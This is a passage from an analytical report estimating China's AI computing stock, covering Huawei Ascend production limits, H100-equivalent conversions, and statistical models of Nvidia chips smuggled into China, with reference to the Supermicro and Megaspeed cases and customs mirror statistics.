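This is an upper limit, because it assumes that Huawei received every stack and lost none in packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and that 80% of packages worked:

- 13 million × 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.04 million 910Cs

Epoch AI then subtracts the memory in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and in 2025. A 910B needs only four memory stacks. The remainder is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026.

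Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic and expected China to run short of HBM by the end of 2025. Their chip counts fit this forecast if we add Epoch AI's allowances for packaging losses and for other Chinese buyers. The Ascends they count for 2024 and 2025 contain only about 8 million stacks, which would leave 5 million, and the allowances take up almost all of that remainder. Epoch AI still finds some HBM left over because it subtracts only the last part of 2024's production, so the two estimates differ over which memory Huawei used earlier that year.

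*中国AI芯片大报告*, a report by the investment research firm Bernstein, named chip manufacturing and advanced packaging, rather than memory, as the probable bottlenecks for 2025. The best evidence that memory was the limit comes from trade talks. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to loosen the controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to foreign chip factories or lithography machines.

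### The dies that TSMC made

TSMC of Taiwan, the world's leading contract chipmaker, made Ascend dies for buyers acting on Huawei's behalf, which early estimates of Ascend output missed because they considered only SMIC. Government officials told CSIS that there were more than 2 million of these dies. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) put the number at 2.9 million and said that Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of wafers through another company, Sophgo. They calculated that the dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

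Physical evidence supports this account. Patel and colleagues reported that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs by April 2025, and that every one contained TSMC dies. In October, TechInsights found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025).

After the discovery, SMIC's yield no longer limited the estimates. In February 2025 the Financial Times had reported a plan for 400,000 Ascends that year. By September SemiAnalysis was estimating 805,000. The Ascends that SemiAnalysis counts for 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies in total. Even if a quarter had been lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed only 2.7 million dies, fewer than TSMC supplied.

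SMIC may therefore have contributed very little before 2026. SemiAnalysis counts some SMIC dies, but McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, thinks it possible that few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs came from SMIC.

A count of the stock includes dies wherever they were made, so an estimate based only on SMIC's output could have missed most of the Ascends in China, even if that output were known exactly. Origin also matters for forecasts, because the TSMC dies were a one-time supply that Patel and colleagues expected to run out by about the middle of 2026.

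### Why the counts for 2024 and 2025 differ

Most of the rival counts come from news reports that don't include the models behind them. Epoch AI collected several, including those from Bernstein and the Chinese news outlet 36kr. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a forecast by Mizuho Securities, and TrendForce (2025) reports one from the Wall Street Journal. IDC's count comes from the Reuters story in Khaleej Times. The H100e column below uses the same conversion rates for every count, 0.34 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

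| Estimator | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2024** | | | | | |
| Financial Times | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 68,000 | Production |
| 36kr | 400,000 | – | – | 136,000 | Shipments |
| Bernstein | 450,000 | – | – | 153,000 | Production |
| SemiAnalysis | about 450,000 | about 50,000 | 507,000 | 190,000 | Shipments, including TSMC dies |
| **2025** | | | | | |
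| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 or fewer | 68,000–154,000 | Capacity |
| Financial Times | 300,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 179,000 | Plan |
| Mizuho | – | – | 700,000 | Mix not given | Forecast shipments, including the older 910A |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 389,000 | Production |
| Wall Street Journal | – | – | over 800,000 | Mix not given | Planned deliveries |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 555,000 | Shipments, including TSMC dies |
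| IDC | – | – | 812,000 | 276,000–625,000 | Cards shipped |

The Commerce Department's figure is the outlier for 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary of commerce, told a congressional hearing that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as quoted by the Indian magazine Swarajya. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he also warned against a false sense of security.

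Capacity is normally higher than output, so a capacity of 200,000 is consistent with shipments of 800,000 only if the capacity figure excludes some chips. Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. If so, 200,000 was a high estimate, because the chips need HBM and China could make hardly any in 2025. The lowest 2024 figure, from the Financial Times, may have a similar explanation, but the reports don't include enough detail to confirm this.

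The Commerce Department's and SemiAnalysis's numbers differ by 400,000 to 490,000 H100e, or roughly a quarter of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The US government soon moved away from the low estimate. Bloomberg reported that by December, estimates that capacity for the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026 had helped persuade the White House to allow H200 sales. The House Select Committee on China quotes that report and disputes it.

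Other differences come from confusing dies with chips. Bloomberg reported that Huawei would make about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, and The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* adds that output of all Ascend dies would reach at most 1 million. At two dies each, the 910Cs would use 600,000. The other 400,000 could make 400,000 910Bs, which use one die each, for a total of 700,000 chips, the same total as Bernstein's. Counting the 1 million dies as 1 million chips would overstate that total by more than 40%.

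McGuire seems to have run into this problem. He says SemiAnalysis estimated 1.5 million dies for 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. But SemiAnalysis's September study puts SMIC's die output at enough for nearly 1.5 million *chips*, and its forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 finished 910Cs is for 2026. McGuire then uses 400,000 as the median case for 2025 and describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimates.

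Estimates with similar chip totals can also differ substantially in computing power. SemiAnalysis's total for 2025 is only 15% above Bernstein's, but it includes far more 910Cs, so it is 43% higher in H100e. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and uses figures of 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. IDC's total doesn't separate the two chips, so it can't be used to confirm the mix.

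### T-Head, Kunlunxin and the smaller makers

Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin are the next largest suppliers in ChinaTalk's count. ChinaTalk gives totals to date, while IDC gives shipments for 2025 alone:

| Maker | ChinaTalk, all years | H100e | IDC, 2025 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head | 470,000 | 70,500 | 265,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 25,800 | 116,000 |

The two sets of numbers are compatible if each company shipped a little over half of its chips in 2025. T-Head would then have shipped about 205,000 in other years. According to China Daily's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market*, sources close to Alibaba said only that T-Head had shipped "several hundred thousand" in all, which fits either number. Cambricon's numbers are easier to check because it has audited sales figures.

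T-Head shipped about a third as many chips as Huawei in 2025, but its chips add much less to the total in H100e because ChinaTalk counts each one as 0.15 of an H100. ChinaTalk uses the same round number for chips from the startup Moore Threads, which suggests that the number is a rough assumption. Doubling the value of each T-Head chip to 0.3 would add 70,500 H100e, or 8% of ChinaTalk's total for Chinese-made chips. Errors in the smaller makers' unit counts matter less. ChinaTalk counts only 25,000 MetaX chips, up to mid-2025, whereas IDC's percentages imply about 66,000 in 2025 alone. Using IDC's number would add about 10,000 H100e.

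The count depends on which chips the definition includes. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million "high-end" data center accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, compared with IDC's 1.65 million. If DIGITIMES used IDC's figure for Huawei, fewer than 100,000 chips would remain for all other Chinese companies. DIGITIMES presumably excludes most of the weaker cards or has a much lower count for Huawei.

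### The same chips in H100-equivalents

Analysts who agree on the number of chips can still disagree about how much computing power they represent. Published 16-bit speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. The H100's speed is 989 trillion, so a stock of 400,000 910B chips could equal 113,000 to 162,000 H100e.

For the 910C, the published 16-bit speeds are close together, at 780 and 800 trillion. The 8-bit speed is the problem, since there is no published figure. Epoch AI assumes that the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits, as the 910B does with whole numbers. But the 910C has no built-in support for the 8-bit floating-point format that the H100 uses. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, reportedly found that in practice a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance at running models. ChinaTalk's 650,000 910Cs are therefore worth:

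- 499,000 H100s, at ChinaTalk's conversion rate
- 390,000, at DeepSeek's 60%
- about 260,000, if the chip is no faster at 8 bits than at 16

The last figure is probably too low for workloads that can use integer arithmetic. The middle one measures performance on particular tasks, so it isn't strictly an H100e figure. Still, the choice of conversion could change the total by more than 200,000 H100e, about as much as leaving out 300,000 910Cs.

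ChinaTalk attributes its wide range for Chinese-made chips mainly to uncertainty about conversion. Epoch AI's simulation varies both chip speeds and unit counts, and its estimates for Huawei are 180,000 H100e for 2024 (130,000–240,000) and 530,000 for 2025 (450,000–620,000). The 2024 interval is wider relative to its median, partly because most of that year's chips were 910Bs. Neither interval allows for the possibility that the 910C gains no speed at 8 bits.

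### Production in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100e, by adding up the number of chips that each source of memory can support. The H100e figures in the table are approximate.

| Chip | Units | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM left over from 2025 | 345,000 |
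| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, totaling 23 million H100e. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power, so its total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, it is at most 6%.

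The 950PR shows how an estimate based on the scarcest input can go wrong. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese factories to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates almost the same number of chips with Chinese-made HBM, although the match is partly luck, since a 950DT needs only four stacks. But Huawei got around the limit by designing the 950PR to work without HBM, and it now makes up half of the estimated total. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei aimed the 950PR at the stage when a model reads the user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed.

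The new chips are also easier to manufacture. A 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each. At the SMIC defect rate implied by a 20% yield on the old die, about 38% of these smaller dies would work, and a wafer would produce around 54 good dies instead of 16. A 950 has less arithmetic speed than a 910C and about half that of an H100, but Huawei would get about twice as much computing power from each wafer.

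Other forecasts for 2026 vary widely. McGuire's median case is 1 million Ascends, and the high case is 2 million. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to account for more than half of the 2.123 million total it forecasts, or at least 1.06 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, the same as Epoch AI's median. Bloomberg's sources, in a report carried by The Japan Times, gave a figure of up to 1.6 million dies, enough for at most 800,000 chips with two dies each. That report dates from September 2025, and Huawei may have raised its plans since. Tom's Hardware gives a target of about 750,000 for the 950PR alone. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that demand still exceeded supply.

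IFP's October 2026 figure for chips inside China is 1.5 to 1.8 million H100e above the estimates for the end of 2025. Even a full year at Epoch AI's rate would account for only about half of that gap. With so few H200s delivered, most of the rest would have to come from smaller Chinese makers and smugglers, unless IFP counted more chips than the others to begin with.

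## Estimating smuggled chips from known cases and reseller counts

Smuggled chips are harder to count than lawful imports or Huawei's output because nobody reports them. Analysts rely instead on evidence of diversion and resale. Indictments and investigative journalism describe diversion, when a restricted chip leaves its lawful supply route on the way to China. Other reporting describes resale by dealers inside China, where selling the chips is legal and many dealers advertise. Almost every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so the two kinds of evidence give two estimates of the same quantity, which shouldn't be added together.

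Three published models use this evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips entered China in 2024 by counting dealers. ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025. Epoch AI covered both years and built a second estimate from alleged cases of diversion.

### Dealers times volume

The CNAS model comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). It mainly multiplies the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each sells in a year.

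Grunewald and Fist started their estimate of the number of sellers from a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report of about 70 advertising online. Their own search of three Chinese websites gave a similar number. They reasoned that the true number could be half or double that, since some sellers have no real stock, some run several storefronts, and some don't advertise at all. Their 90% interval is 38 to 150 sellers. They assumed that each seller handles 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year, and Epoch AI later reused the yearly range.

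With ranges this wide, the natural midpoint is the geometric one, the square root of the lower limit times the upper limit:

- √(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5 dealers
- √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565 chips per dealer
- 75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips

The published median is about 140,000 chips. The model also includes a second route, in which a few cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk and pass on a share of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and passing on 40–99% of them. At the geometric midpoints, this route adds about 63,000 chips. They gave a 75% chance that only the dealer route mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. Including the second route therefore moves the median toward the published figure, but how far depends on the shape of the distributions.

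The weakest input is the volume per dealer. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, which Grunewald and Fist used as the bottom of their range. They set the top much higher because reporters had also found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because larger operations may have escaped notice. That is reasonable, but it makes the midpoint almost eight times the reported average. At 200 chips each, 75 dealers would have sold about 15,000 chips in 2024 rather than 118,000.

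The number of sellers matters less. Wall Street Journal reporters made direct contact with only 25 of the sellers they found. Even if only those 25 were real, the midpoint volume would still give an estimate of 39,000 chips.

Grunewald and Fist had some evidence for a higher volume. Their search found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards, all of them H100s or H200s. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings:

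- 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

This describes the stock on offer in December 2024, and dealers who turn over their stock several times a year would sell far more than that annually. But some listings were probably fake, two listings can offer the same chips, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. They also quote the founder of a Chinese startup who guessed in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s.

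Prices and delivery times are also evidence against the very low totals. In the collected cases, the median price of a smuggled chip was about 1.3 times the manufacturer's suggested price, and delivery took weeks rather than months. If only a few thousand chips were available to a market as large as China's, buyers would normally pay more and wait longer. This evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish a total of 100,000 chips from one of 300,000.

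### The long upper tail

Multiplying the lower limits of the two ranges gives about 7,800 chips, and multiplying the upper limits gives 1.8 million. The geometric midpoint, 118,000, is about fifteen times the lower figure and a fifteenth of the upper one, so the range extends about 110,000 chips below the midpoint and almost 1.7 million above it.

Both inputs are unlikely to be at their limits at once, so the interval for the product is narrower than the range from multiplying those limits together. Epoch AI describes the range for volume as a 95% interval, not a 90% one. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves, the 90% interval for the product runs from about 19,000 to 750,000 chips. The CNAS interval, as Epoch AI reproduces it, is 17,000 to 772,000, so the dealer multiplication accounts for almost all of its width.

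Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about the volume per dealer. Even if China were known to have exactly 75 dealers, the interval would shrink only to about 21,000 to 650,000 chips. The long tail also pulls the mean, or "expected" number, up to about 220,000 chips, almost twice the median.

The width of the interval also depends on how the simulation assigns sales volumes to dealers. In each run, Grunewald and Fist draw one average volume and apply it to every dealer, so if the average is 10,000 chips, all 75 dealers sell 10,000. If they drew a separate volume for each dealer, large and small volumes would offset each other. Under the same lognormal assumptions, the median would rise to about 200,000 and the 90% interval would narrow to roughly 100,000 to 420,000.

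Epoch AI considers the interval from a single draw unrealistically wide and the interval from separate draws unrealistically narrow, so it chose a model in between, where each dealer's volume varies separately but a market-wide shock also moves them all together. That seems right, since a change in enforcement or in Nvidia's supply would affect every dealer. But nobody has sales records from enough dealers to measure how strongly their volumes move together, so the width of the interval is partly a guess.

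Grunewald and Fist suspect that their model tends to overestimate the number of smuggled chips because they focused more on how large-scale smuggling could succeed than on how it could fail.

### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI's diversion model starts from a database of allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nine tenths of the computing power. Supermicro is an American server maker whose co-founder prosecutors have charged, and Megaspeed is the Singaporean cloud company with the 50,000 chips that auditors at first couldn't find.

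Epoch AI discounts each case separately, because an allegation can be false and a diverted chip may never have reached China. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the alleged $2.5 billion worth of servers arrived. For Megaspeed, where the evidence comes from journalism rather than an indictment, it assumes that between none and all of the 50,000 chips arrived. The last column of the table shows the middle of each range, with the smaller cases undiscounted.

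| Allegation | Alleged H100e | Share assumed to have reached China | H100e at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 141,000 | 50–100% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | about 111,000 | 0–100% | 56,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 28,000 | Varies by case | 28,000 |
| Total | about 280,000 | | about 190,000 |

Epoch AI applies a second discount for errors in the reporting as a whole. It assumes that 80% of what remains is accurate, with a 90% interval of 61–94%, which leaves about 152,000 H100e.

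The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that appears in public indictments or news reports. Epoch AI's median for it is about 25%, so the total is four times the discounted allegations:

- at a detection rate of 10%, 152,000 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 1.5 million H100e
- at 25%, 152,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000
- at 80%, 152,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 190,000

Epoch AI's own median for this model is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median is lower than 610,000 presumably because Epoch AI discounts the smaller cases too, and it may not treat every value in a range as equally likely. Varying the detection rate alone across its range moves the estimate across nearly the whole interval.

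### The detection rate

No one has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips, so Epoch AI based its assumption on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It assumed a higher rate than for offenses such as drug smuggling because catching a repeat chip smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments, while finding one package of drugs usually reveals much less about the past. The comparison with fraud is sensible, but it means the most important number in the model is based on an analogy.

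Epoch AI also gives two upper limits for the rate, 80% in its main text and 60% in a footnote. The simulation probably used 60%, because the footnote gives a median of 24.5%, which is the geometric midpoint of 10% and 60%. The geometric midpoint of 10% and 80% would be 28%. The choice affects only the low end of the estimate, where the discounted allegations imply about 250,000 H100e at 60% and 190,000 at 80%.

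Applying a single detection rate to schemes of every size is a bigger problem. Dividing by 25% implies that three chips went undetected for every chip in a known case. Since Supermicro and Megaspeed dominate the known cases, the undetected chips would require the equivalent of seven more schemes of their average size, or a very large number of small ones.

Large schemes could well be easier to detect, because they involve more people, more money and more customers for journalists to call. In the extreme case where the two known large schemes are the only large ones, only the ten smaller cases need to be divided by 25%. The total then falls from 610,000 to about 220,000 H100e, below the lower limit of Epoch AI's final estimate.

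That is probably too strict. BIS put a hold on shipments to Supermicro's Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment made the case public, so investigators may know of other large schemes that they haven't disclosed. But the example shows that the assumption about size matters as much as the rate.

### The resale model and the combined estimate

Epoch AI's second model follows the CNAS multiplication but changes the inputs for 2025. Fewer news reports gave a number of dealers that year, and it was unclear whether the market had grown or shrunk, so Epoch AI widened its range to 20 to 200 dealers. It also raised the ceiling on sales per dealer for April to July 2025, when the US government blocked the H20 and Chinese buyers had more reason to look for smuggled chips. The Financial Times reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in those months,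 far more than the original range allowed.

Finally, Epoch AI scales the estimate up to include chips that never reach the open market because users arrange the imports themselves. It assumes that dealers and brokers handle 82% of smuggled chips, with a range of 57–96%. Dividing the 2024 midpoint of 118,000 chips by 0.82 gives 144,000.

| Epoch AI model, through 2025 | Median H100e | 90% interval |
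|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The resale model has a higher upper limit because it multiplies two wide ranges. Epoch AI combines the models by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion model.

The Financial Times' reporting provides a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate that 480,000 H100e were smuggled into China in 2025. The newspaper found that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China during the H20 restriction, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. A full year at that pace would bring in about 176,000 H100e, a little over a third of Epoch AI's estimate. The newspaper's figure is a minimum, so the two are compatible. But demand for smuggled chips should have been strongest during those months, so Epoch AI's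 estimate can be right only if the reporters missed most of the trade even then.

Converting dollars to chips adds some error. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and buyers in three of the 2024 cases paid about $50,000 per H100. Epoch AI estimated that the $1 billion Chinese buyers paid bought 24,000 chips, or about $42,000 each. More than half of those chips were B200s, which should cost more than H100s, so the true number may be below 24,000.

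The combined interval is very wide relative to China's total stock. China bought lawfully or made 1.2 million H100e. With smuggled chips included, they would make up about a fifth of the total at the lower limit, 35% at the median and 57% at the upper limit. The two limits differ by more than the entire lawful and domestic stock.

### ChinaTalk's simulation for 2025

ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS. For 2025, it ran a similar simulation and adjusted the inputs for the H20 restriction, the arrival of the faster Blackwell chips and reported cases such as the one in the Financial Times. The median was 312,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000. The median had been 240,000 before ChinaTalk raised its lower limit on smuggling in response to news of the Supermicro case.

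The upper limit of ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 is 3.2 times the lower limit. The ratio is almost 7 in Epoch AI's estimate for the same year and about 45 in the CNAS estimate for 2024. The evidence on dealers was thinner in 2025 than in 2024, so it is hard to see why estimates for 2025 should be so much more certain. ChinaTalk warns readers not to take its results as gospel, and its interval probably understates the uncertainty.

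ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 is the sum of 140,000 for 2024 and 312,000 for 2025. As with its national total, ChinaTalk adds the two years' lower limits together, and likewise their upper limits, to get an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. If the errors in the two years were independent, the interval would be narrower, roughly 270,000 to 1.1 million.

### Why chip counts agree better than computing power

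Epoch AI compared the estimates year by year. The middle column below uses CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025.

| Year and unit | CNAS, then ChinaTalk | Epoch AI | Epoch AI higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 24% |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 30% |
| Both years, chips | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 23% |
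| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 54% |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 54% |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) | 47% |

Most of the two-year medians are larger than the sums of the yearly medians. This is normal for lopsided distributions, because a very high draw in either year raises the total by more than a very low draw reduces it. The 452,000 in the middle column exceeds the sum of the yearly figures above it, 415,000, for a different reason. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100, while Epoch AI's reconstruction of the CNAS estimate includes many A100s, worth about a third as much.

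That difference in the assumed mix of chips affects the whole comparison. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) assumed that about 67% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, and Epoch AI assumed about 83%, with A100s making up most of the rest. Dividing the median H100e total by the median number of chips gives 0.76 H100e per chip for CNAS and 0.94 for Epoch AI.

For 2025, the average computing power per smuggled chip depends on how many were Blackwells. Epoch AI assumed that about half were B200s or the newer B300s. Counting that half at 2.5 H100e per chip and the rest at 1 gives an average of 1.75, close to the 1.71 that its medians imply. ChinaTalk's medians imply 1.44, which corresponds to about 30% B200s if all the others were H100s or H200s.

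With ChinaTalk's mix of chips, Epoch AI's 280,000 chips for 2025 would equal about 404,000 H100e. So about 92,000 of the 168,000 H100e gap between the two estimates comes from the number of chips, and about 76,000 from the mix. For 2024, the mix accounts for slightly more than half of the gap.

The evidence for a high share of Blackwells is fairly good. The Financial Times called the B200 the most sought-after and widely available chip in mid-2025, and the Supermicro indictment describes B200 shipments from April of that year. The missing Megaspeed chips also seem to be mostly Blackwells. But a few large cases may not represent the whole trade, since small dealers could be selling older chips. All three models also use the CNAS ranges in some form, so their agreement on chip counts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

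### What the Supermicro case establishes

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026).

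Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The court has postponed Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026), from the news site Startup Fortune.

Supermicro itself is not a defendant. An investigation led by its board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, as Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune.

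Sun's plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy to send restricted servers to China. An estimate of the stock also needs the number of chips that arrived, which the plea doesn't settle because a conspiracy charge depends on an agreement to break the law, not on a quantity. Epoch AI had better evidence of quantity in a much smaller case, Hao Global, where a plea deal supports Epoch's figure of 1,776 H100s.

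The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, all from April and May 2025, according to Epoch AI. It also alleges that most of the servers the Southeast Asian company bought at the defendants' direction went there, and Epoch AI bases its lower limit of $1.25 billion on that statement. If every dollar bought the same mix of chips, the three amounts correspond to very different quantities:

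- $510 million, about 29,000 H100e
- $1.25 billion, about 70,000
- $2.5 billion, about 141,000

Using only the $510 million would reduce the diversion estimate above from 610,000 to about 360,000 H100e. That would be too cautious as a central estimate, since prosecutors clearly believe much more arrived, but the $510 million is the part the indictment quantifies.

Epoch AI converted $2.5 billion into 80,000 chips, which implies a price of about $31,000 per chip. Megaspeed imported 136,000 chips for $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 74,000 chips, so the conversion adds little error compared with the uncertainty about the share that reached China.

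According to Patel's paraphrase, Nvidia has repeatedly said that it complies with export rules and can't see where its hardware goes after it leaves authorized channels. In response to earlier reports of smuggling, the company said that it requires its customers and partners to follow the controls and that illicit trade would burden its business. If Nvidia can't see where its hardware goes after a sale, its records would not show the size of the illicit trade even if it published them.

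### What the Megaspeed case establishes

The evidence about Megaspeed is weaker because it is based on chips that auditors couldn't find rather than chips traced to China. Nvidia's auditors catalogued about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 fewer than the company had imported. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

US authorities nevertheless began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and officials carried out an in-person check in Singapore in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, and the Justice Department is leading the criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export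 control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive American technology. BIS will normally refuse these licenses. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

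The investigation and the Entity List rule show that the US government takes seriously the possibility that the 50,000 chips went to China, but none of this evidence shows that they did. Only Nvidia's auditors are known to have counted the hardware. Nvidia now reports almost nothing missing, but as the seller it has an interest in reporting that. An audit by independent inspectors that matched serial numbers to import records would be much better evidence.

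The result would greatly change the diversion model's estimate. Dropping Megaspeed lowers the estimate from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e, and assuming that all 50,000 chips reached China raises it to about 780,000. One disputed inventory has this much effect because the model divides the known cases by a 25% detection rate, which multiplies any error in them by four.

### Cases that surfaced after the estimate

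Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, and prosecutors have since brought more cases. In early October, the US government charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China, according to Constantin. At $31,000 to $34,000 per chip, that is about 9,000 to 10,000 chips.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that in November Singapore charged a fifth person in a fraud case over Nvidia servers, with 41 counts covering 917 servers. At eight chips each, those servers would hold about 7,300 chips. Epoch AI may already have counted some of these chips, because its table's entries for Aperia and Li Ming total $390 million, the amount Singapore's prosecutors gave for their case in 2025. The charges concern false statements made in buying the servers and do not prove that the chips reached China.

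If all these chips were new to the database and shipped before 2026, they would add about a tenth to its 157,000. They wouldn't necessarily raise the estimated total, because Epoch AI had already assumed that three quarters of smuggled chips were undetected, and that share would include newly reported shipments from 2024 or 2025. An analyst who adds them to the known cases should therefore also raise the detection rate. Keeping it at 25% would add roughly 50,000 chips to the total, after the 80% reporting discount, even if smugglers had moved no more than Epoch AI assumed.

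## Checking the totals against customs records and AI workloads

The smuggling models depend on a detection rate that nobody has measured, so checking their estimates against customs records or AI workloads would be valuable. Customs offices log goods that cross their borders, whether or not a journalist or prosecutor learns of them. Companies buy chips to run AI models, so an analyst can also add up the work those models do and calculate how many chips it requires.

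### How mirror statistics work

When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. Economists call the comparison of the two records mirror statistics. If traders declare everything honestly, the records should roughly agree.

Smuggling should produce Chinese import records with no matching export records. Smugglers have a reason to lie to the exporting country's officials, who may ask for a permit. Importers have less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because dealers can legally sell the same servers in China.

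In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis from September 2026, Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

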